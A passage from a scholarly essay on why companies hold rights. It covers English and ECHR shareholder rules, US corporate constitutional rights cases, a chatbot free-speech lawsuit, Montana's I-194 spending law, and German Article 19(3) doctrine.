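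These complications do not refute the account, since such chains normally lead to somebody with money at stake. A more serious problem arises if the main shareholder is a foundation, because the chain then ends with a legal person that has no members. The strict proxy account gives no justification for the part of the company's rights that would benefit the foundation. One could appeal to the foundation's beneficiaries instead, but they are not members of anything in the chain.

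### Losses that shareholders cannot claim

Members cannot enforce their company's rights, which seems odd if those rights exist for the members' sake. English lawyers call a fall in the value of shares "reflective loss" when it merely reflects the company's own loss. In *Prudential Assurance v Newman Industries (No 2)* (1982), the Court of Appeal imagined a man who owns 99 of a company's 100 shares. A fraudster tricks him into handing over the key to the company's cash box and takes the £100,000 inside, which is all the company has. The shares become worthless, but in the court's view the shareholder has no loss distinct from the company's, and the claim for the money belongs to the company.

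In *Sevilleja v Marex Financial* (2020), the UK Supreme Court reconsidered the rule. Marex was a creditor of two companies whose controller had allegedly emptied them of money. All seven judges allowed Marex to sue him, but they disagreed about shareholders. A majority of four kept the rule for shareholders, reasoning that a share's value follows the company's fortunes. The minority did not think this justified a rule of law and would have dealt with the risk of double recovery in other ways. English law thus lets an outsider sue in some cases where a member cannot.

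The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly on shareholders in *Agrotexim v Greece* (1995). Six companies that together owned just over half of a brewery's shares complained that the Athens authorities had interfered with the brewery's land and so reduced the value of their shares. The court refused to treat them as victims. It noted that shareholders and boards often disagree about whether a company's rights have been infringed and what to do about it, so letting shareholders apply would make it hard to determine who was entitled to bring a case. It allowed an exception when a company clearly cannot apply through its own organs or, if it is being wound up, through its liquidators. The brewery was in liquidation, but the court saw no reason why its liquidators could not have acted.

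The proxy theorist can reply by citing trusts. A trustee holds property solely for the beneficiaries, yet they ordinarily cannot sue a stranger who damages it. So the person who may enforce a right need not be the person whose interests justify it. Members also have reasons to want the rule. If Anna could collect her 50,000 euros directly, the money would bypass the company's creditors, who would then lend on worse terms. The board can also reach a single, final settlement with the supplier. If the directors wrongly refuse to sue, the Companies Act 2006 lets a member ask the court for permission to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

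This is a good defence of the new-right version, but not of the sum version, on which Anna should have a claim to half. The tool version also has a problem, because a client who can speak through a lawyer can usually speak for herself instead. People who think companies have interests of their own will say that the shareholder cannot sue because the loss is really the company's. The cases are consistent with both this explanation and the proxy theorist's, since a rule that gives one body control of the claim makes sense under either.

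### Members who disagree

Suppose Anna wants to sue the supplier and Bruno would rather keep doing business with him. They disagree about tactics, but both want the company to make money, and by investing they accepted a procedure for settling such disagreements. A proxy theorist can say that the decision serves them both as shareholders even if one loses the vote.

The case is different if the company advertises in support of a candidate Bruno detests. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending, Justice John Paul Stevens asked in dissent who is speaking when a corporation speaks. He thought it was presumably not the customers or employees, and not realistically the shareholders, who have little to do with daily decisions. He thought the directors had a better claim, but they generally may not spend the company's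 money on personal ends.

Wright develops this into an argument against the tool version. She argues that a business corporation is an agent with no moral right to free speech of its own, but this leaves open whether it could exercise its members' rights. Preda has suggested that will theorists cannot object to individuals transferring rights to groups. Wright replies that free speech, unlike property, is an innate right, which nobody can sell or give away. Members can only authorize an organization to express particular opinions, or opinions of a certain kind, as the group's.

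She then asks when members have done this. On Margaret Gilbert's theory, the basic case of a group opinion requires people to jointly commit to holding it as a body, each openly expressing a willingness to do so. This is too demanding for a large organization. Raimo Tuomela therefore lets a board or other operative members make the commitment, provided the rest tacitly go along with it because of an accepted system of authority. So the American Civil Liberties Union can support a racist group's right to march even if only its board has considered the question.

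Wright thinks business corporations have no such system. Their organizing purpose is to increase the value of each shareholder's shares, and the shareholders' goals are likewise individual. She compares them to gym members who joined to use the exercise machines. If the gym announces that everyone should exercise for 20 minutes three times a week, people will take this as the management's opinion, or perhaps as what most members would say if polled. The members did not authorize the gym to speak for them by joining, even about fitness. A business corporation could at most restate its own purpose on its shareholders' behalf.

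One might object that a company campaigning against a tax on its products is pursuing the purpose for which people invested. Wright can answer that the shareholders have agreed to let managers spend money, but have not agreed that the resulting statements are theirs. On this view, the campaign may be a legitimate use of property, but it is not an exercise of the shareholders' freedom of speech. This answer is plausible for a listed company, but less so for a company whose two owners share an opinion and set out to publicize it, or for a family business run on shared religious principles, like the one in *Hobby Lobby*. Wright also accepts that her arguments may not apply to non-profit organizations in the same way, and Citizens United was a non-profit.

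Her conclusion is about moral rights, and she leaves open whether corporations might have a legal right to free speech on some other basis. A voter may want to hear a company's view on a tax even if the company speaks for none of its shareholders.

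## How American courts have justified corporate constitutional rights

The US Constitution does not mention corporations. It gives rights to "persons", "citizens" and "the people", so judges have had to decide clause by clause whether a company can claim them. Pollman argues in *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood* that the doctrine began with the limited aim of protecting individuals' property and contracts, and that the Supreme Court later expanded it without a coherent explanation. Judges have given different reasons in different cases. Some appeal to the corporation's members and others to the charter that created it, while the leading free-speech cases rely heavily on listeners' interests.

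### The members behind the name

In the first of these cases, Georgia officials seized silver from the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States to cover a state tax. The bank sued them in federal court, which could hear the dispute only if it was between citizens of different states. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Justice William Johnson dismissed the suit in the lower court because the bank's officials were "so totally sunk in their corporate state of existence" that their own citizenship was irrelevant. The Supreme Court reversed in *Bank of United States v. Deveaux* (1809). Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a corporation is "certainly not a citizen", but held that its members were citizens and could exercise their right to sue in the corporate name.

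This is the tool version of the proxy account, and it makes the corporation's right depend on who its members are. Under the rules of the time, a single shareholder from Georgia would have kept the bank out of federal court. That was unworkable for railroads with investors in many states, so in 1844 the Court began to treat a corporation as a citizen of the state that chartered it. In 1853 it reconciled this with *Deveaux* by presuming that all the shareholders lived in that state and allowing nobody to prove otherwise. The Court still referred to the members, but their actual citizenship no longer affected the result.

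Later courts cited *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) as authority for corporate personhood, although the Court's opinion did not decide that question. California let most landowners, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages when it taxed their property. Southern Pacific argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the clause covered corporations, because all the justices thought it did. The court reporter printed the remark in his notes above the opinion. In the opinion itself, the Court ruled for the railroad because state assessors had included the fences along the track in their valuation, which they had no authority to do.

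In the lower court, Justice Stephen Field had reasoned that people should not lose the constitutional protection of their property by incorporating, so judges should look past the corporate name to the individuals it represents. In 1888 the Supreme Court held, in another opinion by Field, that corporations are persons under the clause because they are associations of individuals. This is a good argument for taxes, because an unfair tax on a solvent railroad makes its shareholders poorer.

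The argument is more controversial when the right concerns religion. The Green family owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft stores with about 13,000 employees. Federal rules required the company's health plan to cover contraceptives, and the Greens believed that four of the methods could destroy embryos. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) let the company refuse to cover those four. It held that corporations are given rights to protect the people associated with them, including shareholders, officers and employees. It reasoned that merchants would otherwise have to choose between the benefits of incorporation and legal protection for their faith.

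This explanation doesn't account well for the employees, since some of them presumably wanted the coverage that the company refused to provide. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the workers at a business, unlike the members of a church, do not share its religion. In practice the decision protected the owners, which was easy because they were a family who agreed with each other. The decision interpreted a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, so it did not settle whether a business has religious rights under the Constitution.

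### The charter

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Marshall also wrote an often quoted description of a corporation, calling it "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". As a "mere creature of law", it has only the properties that its charter gives it, expressly or as incidental to its existence. Taken alone, this suggests that a legislature may take away whatever it has given a corporation.

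Marshall reached the opposite result. New Hampshire had passed laws enlarging Dartmouth's board of trustees and bringing the college under state control. He held that the royal charter of 1769 was a contract, which the Constitution barred the state from impairing. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) criticizes earlier scholars for finding "talismanic meaning" in Marshall's two sentences about artificial beings.

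The college in Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819) had no shareholders. Its original donors were dead, its trustees had no financial stake, and no particular student had a right to a place. Marshall therefore asked who could complain if the state broke the contract, and suggested that the trustees might stand in for the founders and assert all the rights the founders had had. The case thus protects a corporation for the sake of its donors' plans, which a strict proxy account cannot justify because it considers only the rights of members.

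Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. States soon did this routinely, so Marshall's view of the corporation as a "mere creature of law" leaves a modern company with less protection from the state than Dartmouth had.

### "Purely personal" rights

The Supreme Court treats some constitutional rights as "purely personal" and denies them to corporations altogether. The main example is the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an officer of a company under investigation for antitrust offences refused to give the company's papers to a grand jury. The Court held that he could not claim the privilege on the company's behalf. It added that a government that charters a corporation may inspect its books to check that the corporation has stayed within its powers.

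The same opinion that treated the corporation as a creature of the state under the Fifth Amendment also described it as "an association of individuals under an assumed name" and gave it Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. The court found that the demand for the company's papers was too broad.

The proxy account does not explain very well why corporations lack the privilege against self-incrimination, because a company's records can help convict its owner. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president of two small companies had to produce their records even though doing so might incriminate him. The only concession was that prosecutors could not use his personal act of handing them over as evidence against him. A better explanation is that the privilege spares people the ordeal of choosing between self-accusation, perjury and punishment for silence, which a company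 does not go through.

*FCC v. AT&T* (2011) began when a trade association of AT&T's competitors asked the Federal Communications Commission for documents that AT&T had handed over during an investigation. Freedom-of-information law exempts some records whose release would invade "personal privacy". AT&T argued that because the statute defines "person" to include corporations, "personal" must include them too. The Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that adjectives can have meanings of their own, as "crabbed" does from "crab", and that "personal" ordinarily refers to human beings. The Court was again interpreting a statute rather than the Constitution, and that statute protects companies' trade secrets under a separate exemption.

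*Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* argues that judges who treat a corporation as a legal person give it rights of its own instead of its members' rights, and that it should have only the rights appropriate to such a person. On this view, critics who want corporations to have fewer rights should welcome corporate personhood. *Deveaux* supports this, since the bank got into court only because Marshall relied on its members' rights rather than its own. The view still needs a test of which rights are appropriate to a corporation. The Supreme Court's own test, in a 1978 footnote, gives judges a lot of discretion because it depends on the nature, history and purpose of each constitutional guarantee.

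### Blair and Pollman's objection

In *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, Blair and Pollman (2015) find a common rationale in two centuries of Supreme Court cases. They argue that the Court has granted rights to corporations because they represent associations of people. On this view, a corporation's rights derive from those people and exist to protect their rights.

Blair and Pollman argue that this rationale made sense for most of the nineteenth century but fit some business corporations poorly by the century's end, and they criticize the Court for failing to take account of the change. A large listed company today has a shifting body of investors, so it does not represent an identifiable group of people who came together for a shared purpose. Blair and Pollman would therefore distinguish between kinds of corporation, whereas the Court has tended to reason about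 them all together. On their view, an advocacy group or a family firm may have a good claim to a right even if a listed bank does not.

The objection is stronger for some rights than for others. Shareholders who have nothing else in common still lose money if the government seizes the company's factory, so the derivative account can justify protecting the property of even the largest company. It gives much less support to protecting a listed company's political speech, because its shareholders probably have no shared opinion.

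### The audience

A defender of corporate speech can reply that the right exists for the public's benefit more than for the owners'. The Supreme Court took this approach in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts was about to hold a referendum on a graduated income tax, and two banks and three other companies wanted to campaign against it. State law made it a crime for them to spend money on a referendum that did not materially affect their business, and it specified that taxes on individuals never did. The state's highest court had asked how far corporations have free-speech rights. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a majority of five, thought the court should have asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect. Debate about a referendum plainly is such speech, and he thought it could inform the public equally well whether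 it came from a corporation or an individual.

In Hohfeld's terms, the First Amendment gives speakers an immunity by denying the legislature the power to abridge their speech. In First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978), Justice Powell began with this limit on the legislature and asked what purpose it served. The banks could then claim the immunity without showing that they or their shareholders had any interest in expressing themselves.

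*Citizens United* relied on the same reasoning in 2010. The majority wrote of citizens' right "to inquire, to hear, to speak, and to use information to reach consensus", which Akintola quotes in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending*. But the majority also called corporations associations of citizens, and Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence relied mainly on people's freedom to speak together with others. The decision therefore has two justifications, one based on listeners and one based on members, and Blair and Pollman's objection affects only the second.

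Protecting speech for the sake of its audience is the most far-reaching justification in these cases, because it requires neither members nor a speaker with interests. A foundation has no members, but voters can still learn from the research it publishes on a proposed tax. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had the post office hold back what it classed as communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court ruled this way because the law burdened the addressees, and it did not consider whether the foreign publishers had any rights under the American Constitution.

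However, the audience's interest in information justifies a company's freedom to speak only as far as the audience benefits. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisements to mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers, so an advertiser has little interest in withholding the facts. A year later, the Court stopped California from making a utility company include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. The audience's interest does not explain that result, because the newsletter would have given customers more information. The lead opinion protected the company's own choice of message. Justice William Rehnquist objected that to attribute a mind to a company for the purposes of freedom of conscience was "to confuse metaphor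 with reality". Unless the newsletter case was wrongly decided, corporate speech rights must have some justification besides the audience's interest.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent in *Bellotti* that a ban on corporate spending leaves shareholders and managers free to express the same opinions with their own money. If so, listeners lose fairly little. But a bank may have better information than its shareholders about the effects of a tax, and an argument nobody pays to publicize may not reach many voters. Listeners could also have reason to want limits if, as Justice Stevens worried in *Citizens United*, heavy corporate spending would crowd out other speakers. Whether listeners gain from corporate speech is partly an empirical question, and the majorities mostly assumed that more speech is better.

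As with Raz's journalist, perhaps the voters hold this right and the bank merely invokes it. American courts can usually avoid deciding whose right it is by letting a company assert its audience's rights in its own defence.

### Chatbot output

The company behind the chatbot service Character.AI tried to rely on its audience's rights in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots, killed himself in February 2024. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots produce. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. In her view, the company had compared the output to video games and other protected media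 without explaining why words strung together by a large language model are expression. Most of the claims went ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had ruled on the question.

A trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, but it raises a question that *Bellotti* left open, which is whether protected speech must come from someone who means to express something. People wrote both the banks' advertisements and the propaganda in *Lamont*. If such a speaker is required, protecting speech for the audience's sake still requires a speaker, though not one with interests. If all that matters is what listeners can learn, it is hard to see why the source should count, since a chatbot's explanation of a tax may be as informative as a bank's. Even if a speaker is required, some chatbot output could still be protected by attributing it to the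 developers who shaped it or the user who asked for it.

### The Montana Plan

A proposal in Montana is meant to make these arguments irrelevant. In 2012 the Supreme Court applied *Citizens United* to strike down the state's 1912 ban on corporate election spending. In 2025 a new non-profit, the Transparent Election Initiative, proposed that the state stop giving corporations the power to spend money on politics. The theory comes from a Center for American Progress document, which claims that once a state withholds this power, "the right to do so has no meaning" (quoted in KTVU, *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics*, 2026).

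The first version was a constitutional amendment that would have revoked all the powers of "artificial persons" and given back only some. The Montana Supreme Court kept it off the ballot in *Transparent Election Initiative v. Knudsen*, decided on 6 January 2026. State law requires a separate vote on each constitutional change, and the court noted that a voter might want to restrict corporate political spending but no other corporate activity. A narrower amendment, CI-135, led to a dispute in June over the wording of the attorney general's summary. The Missoula Current reports that the court objected to the summary because it used "powers" as if it meant "rights", which could mislead voters into thinking that the measure expressly revoked constitutional rights.

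Voters instead voted on an ordinary statute, Initiative 194. It passed on 3 November 2026 with about 65% of the vote, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, an artificial person has no legal capacity to spend money for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Any such spending is void, and an organization that attempts it forfeits limited liability and its other charter privileges. To regain them, it must, among other things, give up the full amount it spent. The law covers non-profits and out-of-state companies that do business in Montana, but exempts political committees and the distribution of news and commentary.

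I-194 assumes the concession theory. Its findings state that corporations "exist only by virtue of powers affirmatively extended by the state", which closely resembles Marshall's "mere creature of law". The theory has some judicial support. Rehnquist quoted Marshall's description in his *Bellotti* dissent and argued that a state granting companies perpetual life and limited liability for economic purposes need not let them use those advantages in politics.

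However, the distinction between powers and rights may not achieve what the sponsors want. Under I-194 a brewery can still pay for a billboard about its beer, but not for one about a beer tax. It loses the power to buy advertising only for certain subjects, which is the kind of selection that an immunity against the legislature is supposed to prevent. In *Citizens United* the Court also rejected the idea that a state can require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for corporate privileges. The concession theory is a reasonable answer to the claim that the brewery has a natural right to speak, but not to the argument based on the audience's interests, because voters' interest in hearing about the tax does not come from the brewery's charter. The exemption for news raises the same difficulty. A newspaper company is also created by statute, so there must be another reason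 for exempting it, most likely its readers' interest in the news.

The sponsors can appeal to the audience too. Jeff Mangan, who leads the campaign, argues in MTPR's *'Montana Plan' ballot initiative aims to end dark money spending in Montana* (2026) that the law would make politics more transparent by letting voters see which people had paid for an advertisement.

Several non-profits and the Montana Republican Party filed a federal lawsuit, *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, within two days of the vote. Their complaint uses both of the justifications in *Citizens United*. According to Akintola, they argue that the law stops individuals from pooling their resources and diminishes Montanans' right to hear. The party is not a corporation, but Winger (2026) explains in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* that it claims to be injured because it often benefits from corporate spending.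 Hawaii passed a similar law earlier in the year, to take effect in July 2027, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced its own suit in *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026).

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, then declined to defend the initiative, citing *Bellotti* and *Citizens United*, though he will enforce the law until a court rules on it (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*). By 20 November, the Transparent Election Initiative had asked to defend the law in his place (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*), and no ruling on the law's constitutionality had been reported.

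## Fundamental rights of legal persons in German constitutional law

Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, extends fundamental rights to domestic legal persons so far as the nature of each right allows. German judges therefore do not have to ask whether words such as "person" and "citizen" cover a company. Becker (2019) notes in *Grundrechtsberechtigung juristischer Personen (Art. 19 Abs. 3 GG)* that the Weimar constitution did not settle the matter and that the European catalogues of rights contain no general rule on it. Article 19(3) does not explain why legal persons should have these rights, and the drafting history offers hardly any clues. German lawyers have proposed two main explanations. One appeals to the freedom of the people behind a legal person, and the other to the danger that the state poses to the legal person itself.

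### The wording of Article 19(3)

Fundamental rights are those in the first section of the Basic Law, such as property, occupational freedom and freedom of religion. A few rights elsewhere in the text work in much the same way, including the right to be heard in court. When a French company brought a complaint, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the restriction of fundamental rights to domestic legal persons does not apply to the right to be heard. According to Ehlers (2024), in *Die Grundrechtsberechtigung ausländischer juristischer Personen*, the Court reasoned that this right is an objective principle of procedure and must benefit anyone who can be a party to the case.

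"Legal persons" include companies, registered associations and foundations, as well as some bodies without full legal personality. An unincorporated branch of a political party complained that an election law treated it unequally. The Court let the branch rely on the right to equal treatment because, it said, parties have this right whatever their legal form. Becker concludes that any organization that the legal system has given some rights can invoke the fundamental rights that protect the activity in question.

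Whether a legal person is "domestic" depends on its seat, meaning the place where its management actually makes most of its decisions. The nationality of its owners is irrelevant. When an international law firm organized as an American partnership complained about a search of its Munich office, where about 30 lawyers worked, the Court refused to treat the worldwide partnership as domestic. Ehlers points to an earlier, little-noticed decision in which the Court treated another international firm as domestic because the German offices that prosecutors had searched were organizationally independent. Companies from other EU countries are also protected if they have a sufficient connection with Germany, because EU law forbids discrimination against them.

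On Becker's reading, the "nature" of a right depends on what the right is meant to protect. A company can demand that the judge assigned by law hear its case, but it cannot vote. Early drafts of the article listed the rights that legal persons hold, including equality, religious freedom and property. Because the final article has no such list, the Court has to examine each right separately.

The Federal Constitutional Court separates the part of occupational freedom that concerns a person's life from the part that concerns trade, and gives companies only the second. The headnotes of its 1979 judgment on employee co-determination, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, describe an occupation as a person's task in life and a way for the personality to take full shape. None of this applies to a company. For legal persons, according to the headnotes, the right protects the freedom to carry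 on a business, provided that a human being could carry it on in the same way. The Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 27 April 2021* repeats this condition in a case brought by two companies that sold a veterinary drug. They objected that a public authority had used their environmental data to authorize a competitor's generic version. They lost, but the Court accepted that occupational freedom protects business secrets, since a firm that pays for know-how may be unable to recover the cost if its rivals get it free.

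### Looking through to the people

The Court set out its general theory in its decision of 2 May 1967. A public pension insurer in Westphalia had sued the state to recover money and lost in the civil courts. The Court regarded the insurer, a legal person of public law, as part of the state's indirect administration. It held that fundamental rights do not in principle apply to such bodies when they carry out public tasks, so the insurer could not bring a constitutional complaint.

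The Court reasoned that fundamental rights start from the dignity and freedom of the individual human being, so a legal person should share in them only if its formation and activity express the free development of the human beings behind it. German lawyers call looking through the legal person to these people *Durchgriff* (penetration), and they call the people its "personal substrate".

Anna and Bruno's company easily passes the personal substrate test. They chose to set it up, put their money into it and trade through it, so the state interferes with something they freely built if it confiscates the company's stock. The pension insurer also has people behind it: the workers who pay contributions and the pensioners who depend on them. Many of them have more at stake than a typical shareholder. But the state created the insurer to carry out a public task, and its activity is hardly an expression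 of their freedom. The personal substrate must therefore consist of people who exercise their own freedom through the organization, not just people who have an interest in it.

This makes the doctrine a special kind of proxy account, similar to Dan-Cohen's account of derivative autonomy rights. The doctrine doesn't obviously limit the relevant people to members, although members are the ones who most clearly form a company and act through it.

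The doctrine is less demanding than it sounds if "free development" has its usual constitutional meaning. Ludwigs, Zentgraf and Axmann (2022), in *Entscheidungssammlung Staatsrecht*, summarize the 1957 *Elfes* judgment on the authorities' refusal to give a politician a passport. The Court held that the right to the free development of one's personality covers freedom of action in general, not only what is central to a person's moral and intellectual life. In later cases, the Court included contracts and other economic dealings. On this reading, Dana expresses her freedom by registering a company to save tax, and so does an investor who buys a few shares in a listed bank. Blair and Pollman's complaint that the shareholders of such a bank have no common purpose would then matter less in Germany than in the United States. This reading may stretch the idea too far for people who own shares only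 through a pension fund.

*Die Grundrechtsberechtigung juristischer Personen* (2021) finds support for the doctrine in the structure of the Basic Law, which has one complaint procedure for violations of fundamental rights and another for municipalities defending their right to self-government. It infers that the first procedure is meant only for legal persons with free individuals behind them. The separate procedure is decent evidence that the drafters did not think of municipalities as ordinary holders of fundamental rights, but it is weaker evidence about private bodies without members.

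The doctrine also fits badly with the Court's own reading of "domestic". A company with its seat in Hamburg can invoke property rights under the Basic Law even if all its shareholders are American, but a company with its seat in New York cannot, even if all its shareholders are German. If the rights exist for the sake of the people behind the company, it is odd to ignore their nationality. Himmelseher (2023), in *Grundrechtssubjektivität im staatlichen Binnenverhältnis*, accuses the Court of applying a double standard. Becker defends the seat rule as respecting the distinct character of legal persons, but this defence fits better with a theory that does not base their rights on the people behind them.

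### The typical-danger test

Many scholars would ask instead whether the legal person is in a *grundrechtstypische Gefährdungslage*, a situation that exposes it to the kind of danger fundamental rights typically guard against. This test does not require identifying the people behind the legal person. The state can tax, search, license and expropriate. An organization that is subject to these powers as a private individual is, and that cannot respond with public powers of its own, needs protection for the same reason the individual does.

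Papenbrock (2019), in *Die Grundrechtsberechtigung juristischer Personen des öffentlichen Rechts bei Beteiligung eines ausländischen Staates*, contrasts a human-centred understanding of fundamental rights, to which penetration belongs, with a functional one, to which the danger test belongs. Himmelseher favours the danger test and tries to make it more precise with two criteria. The legal person must be at some distance from the authority that interferes with it, for example because it has a right to govern itself or belongs to a separate level of the state, and its interests must be comparable to those of a private party in the same position. He would consider the two criteria together and would still treat rights for state bodies as an exception.

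The tests agree about most private companies, since the people who set up a business usually expose it to the state's powers by doing so. They can come apart in two ways:

| | Exposed to the state like a private party | Not exposed in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Free individuals behind it | A company that the state taxes | A private company while it exercises powers the state has delegated to it |
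| No free individuals behind it | A company owned by a foreign state | A public authority that receives orders from its ministry |

Penetration, as the Court formulated it in 1967, denies substantive fundamental rights to any organization without a personal substrate, however badly the state treats it. For supporters of the danger test, exposure to the state can take the place of a personal substrate. The table's top right cell suggests that a personal substrate is also not sufficient for these rights. A firm that inspects vehicles for the state may have private owners, but when it refuses a certificate it exercises public power over a motorist, and it would be strange for it to invoke its own freedom against him.

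Exposure to the state is not enough, because Article 19(3) also requires the particular right to suit a legal person. A company, for example, cannot vote, even if it is as exposed to electoral law as its owners are.

Supporters of penetration can object that the danger test leaves out why the danger matters. If the state seizes an organization's assets and no human being is worse off or less free, it is unclear why a constitution should prevent the seizure. The phrase "typical danger" does not help, because deciding which dangers are typical requires knowing whom fundamental rights protect. This objection is fair against the test as a justification of rights, but weaker against its use in court. Judges could adopt the test because it reliably identifies the cases in which somebody needs protection, and leave open whether that is a member, an outsider or the organization itself.

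### Foundations

A foundation consists of assets dedicated to a purpose and has no members. Becker nevertheless lists recognized foundations among the private legal persons that can hold fundamental rights. The danger test can explain this, because the state can confiscate a foundation's property or ban the research it publishes, just as it can with a company.

A foundation's personal substrate is harder to find. In *Stiftung und Verfassung*, Scholz and Langer (1990) call this problem the foundation's "impersonality" and distinguish three replies. One can look through the foundation to its founder, its beneficiaries or the people who run it.

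While the founder is alive, she is the natural choice for the person behind the foundation. By giving away her fortune for a purpose, she exercises her freedom as much as an investor does. But if she died a century ago, nobody's free development is at stake when the state interferes today. One could reply, as Chief Justice Marshall did in the *Dartmouth College* case, that the law should keep protecting what the dead donors set up. That is a reason to respect her plan, but it is not based on the freedom of a living person behind the foundation.

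A foundation's beneficiaries are often alive and have a great deal to lose, but they usually did not form the foundation and do not direct it. A child who receives a scholarship is not expressing her freedom through the foundation's investments. Being affected is not enough to supply a personal substrate, since otherwise the pensioners would have supplied one for the Westphalian insurer. A foundation that maintains a ruined castle may not even have definite beneficiaries.

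The only people left to consider are the board members. They act freely in some sense, and a ban on the foundation's work would affect their own work. But they must carry out the founder's purpose whether or not they share it, and they may not use the assets for their own benefit. Relying on their interests would also justify giving fundamental rights to state agencies, whose managers are human beings with careers as well.

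Scholz and Langer's main example of the difficulty is Stiftung Warentest, which tests consumer products and publishes the results. It is a foundation under private law, but its founder was the Federal Republic of Germany. It began in 1964 with almost no income except government grants. By 1989 it covered more than three quarters of its budget of over 55 million marks itself and sold about 750,000 copies of its magazine each month. Looking through the foundation to its founder leads to the state, against which fundamental rights are supposed to protect people. The magazine's readers benefit from the foundation's independence, but they didn't create the foundation.

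Scholz and Langer think the answer for this foundation should vary with its functions and the kind of protection, which seems sensible. When the foundation publishes a critical test of a car, it is exposed to government pressure much as a private magazine would be. When the government decides how large a grant to give it, the comparison with a private publisher is less convincing. The danger test can account for this difference, but looking at who founded the foundation cannot, because the founder is the same in both cases.

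A defender of penetration could accept all three replies and choose between them case by case, looking to a living founder where there is one and otherwise to beneficiaries or board members. This would probably match existing law. But the doctrine would then require only that an organization have some connection to human beings, which nearly every organization has, including those the Court wants to exclude.

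### Municipalities and other public bodies

The state can reduce the value of land that a town owns. For example, a planned reactor could make a town's fields and a farmer's neighbouring fields harder to lease. Badura (1984), in *Eigentumsschutz der drittbetroffenen Gemeinde im atomrechtlichen Genehmigungsverfahren*, examined the position of a municipality whose property is affected by the licensing of a nuclear installation.

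The town fails the penetration test for a property right under the Basic Law, because its residents did not come together to form it and it holds the field as a public body. The result of the danger test is less clear. The town did not issue the licence, and its field is as close to the reactor as the farmer's. But the town is part of the state in a broad sense, can bring a separate constitutional complaint to protect its self-government, and does not need the field for a private life or business. Himmelseher lists interference with property as one situation in which a public body might be sufficiently like a private owner. Someone who gives more weight to why the constitution protects property could decide against the town under the same test.

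The Court generally denies fundamental rights to public bodies, and Ehlers sets out several arguments for this besides the missing personal substrate. One is that the state cannot both hold a fundamental right and be bound by it. Another is that disputes between parts of the state are about competences. A third is that public administration would become too rigid if every agency could defend its position with fundamental rights. Ehlers thinks the first argument is too crude, since "the state" consists of many separate bodies, and the federal government can harm a town as an outsider would.

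Public broadcasters, state universities and churches organized under public law are exceptions, and can invoke the rights tied to their work, such as freedom of broadcasting, research and religion. A town that owns a field belongs to none of these groups. Penetration explains the exception fairly well for a church, whose believers practise their faith through it, and for a university, through which scholars do research. It explains the exception for a broadcaster less well. A broadcaster's journalists have freedoms of their own, but the better reason to protect the organization is that a government could otherwise control what the public hears. That argument rests on danger and on the interests of outsiders. Ehlers regards these exceptions as inconsistent with the Court's general theory and would use the danger test throughout.

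### Vattenfall

The energy company Vattenfall belongs entirely to the Swedish state. After the Fukushima disaster, Germany changed the terms of its nuclear phase-out to the disadvantage of the plants' operators, and in 2012 Vattenfall brought a constitutional complaint. The complainant was a domestic company under private law, so it seemed to satisfy the wording of Article 19(3), even though its ultimate owner was a foreign state.

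Papenbrock reports that the Constitutional Court, in its judgment of 6 December 2016, allowed Vattenfall to rely on fundamental rights because of the special features of the case. The court did not settle the general question. According to Ehlers, it read the Basic Law in the light of European law, which protects the freedom of companies from one member state to do business in another.

The result is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement of a personal substrate. Swedish citizens would ultimately benefit from compensation, but they didn't freely form Vattenfall as Anna and Bruno formed their company. If they still counted as its personal substrate, every German public authority would have one too, consisting of German citizens. The danger test fits the result better, because Sweden has no public powers over a reactor in Germany and its company was as subject to the German legislature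 as a privately owned competitor. The argument about being on both sides of a right doesn't apply either, since the Basic Law doesn't bind Swedish authorities.

Even so, the judgment does not clearly support the danger test. The Court relied on European law to justify an exception, and a company owned by a state outside the EU could not use that argument in the same way. Becker points to another passage, in which the Court said it had based its rule against public bodies on several reasons, some of which supplement each other. It did not say which was decisive. If a personal substrate is only one consideration among several, it is no longer a necessary condition, and the Court has moved some way from its 1967 position.

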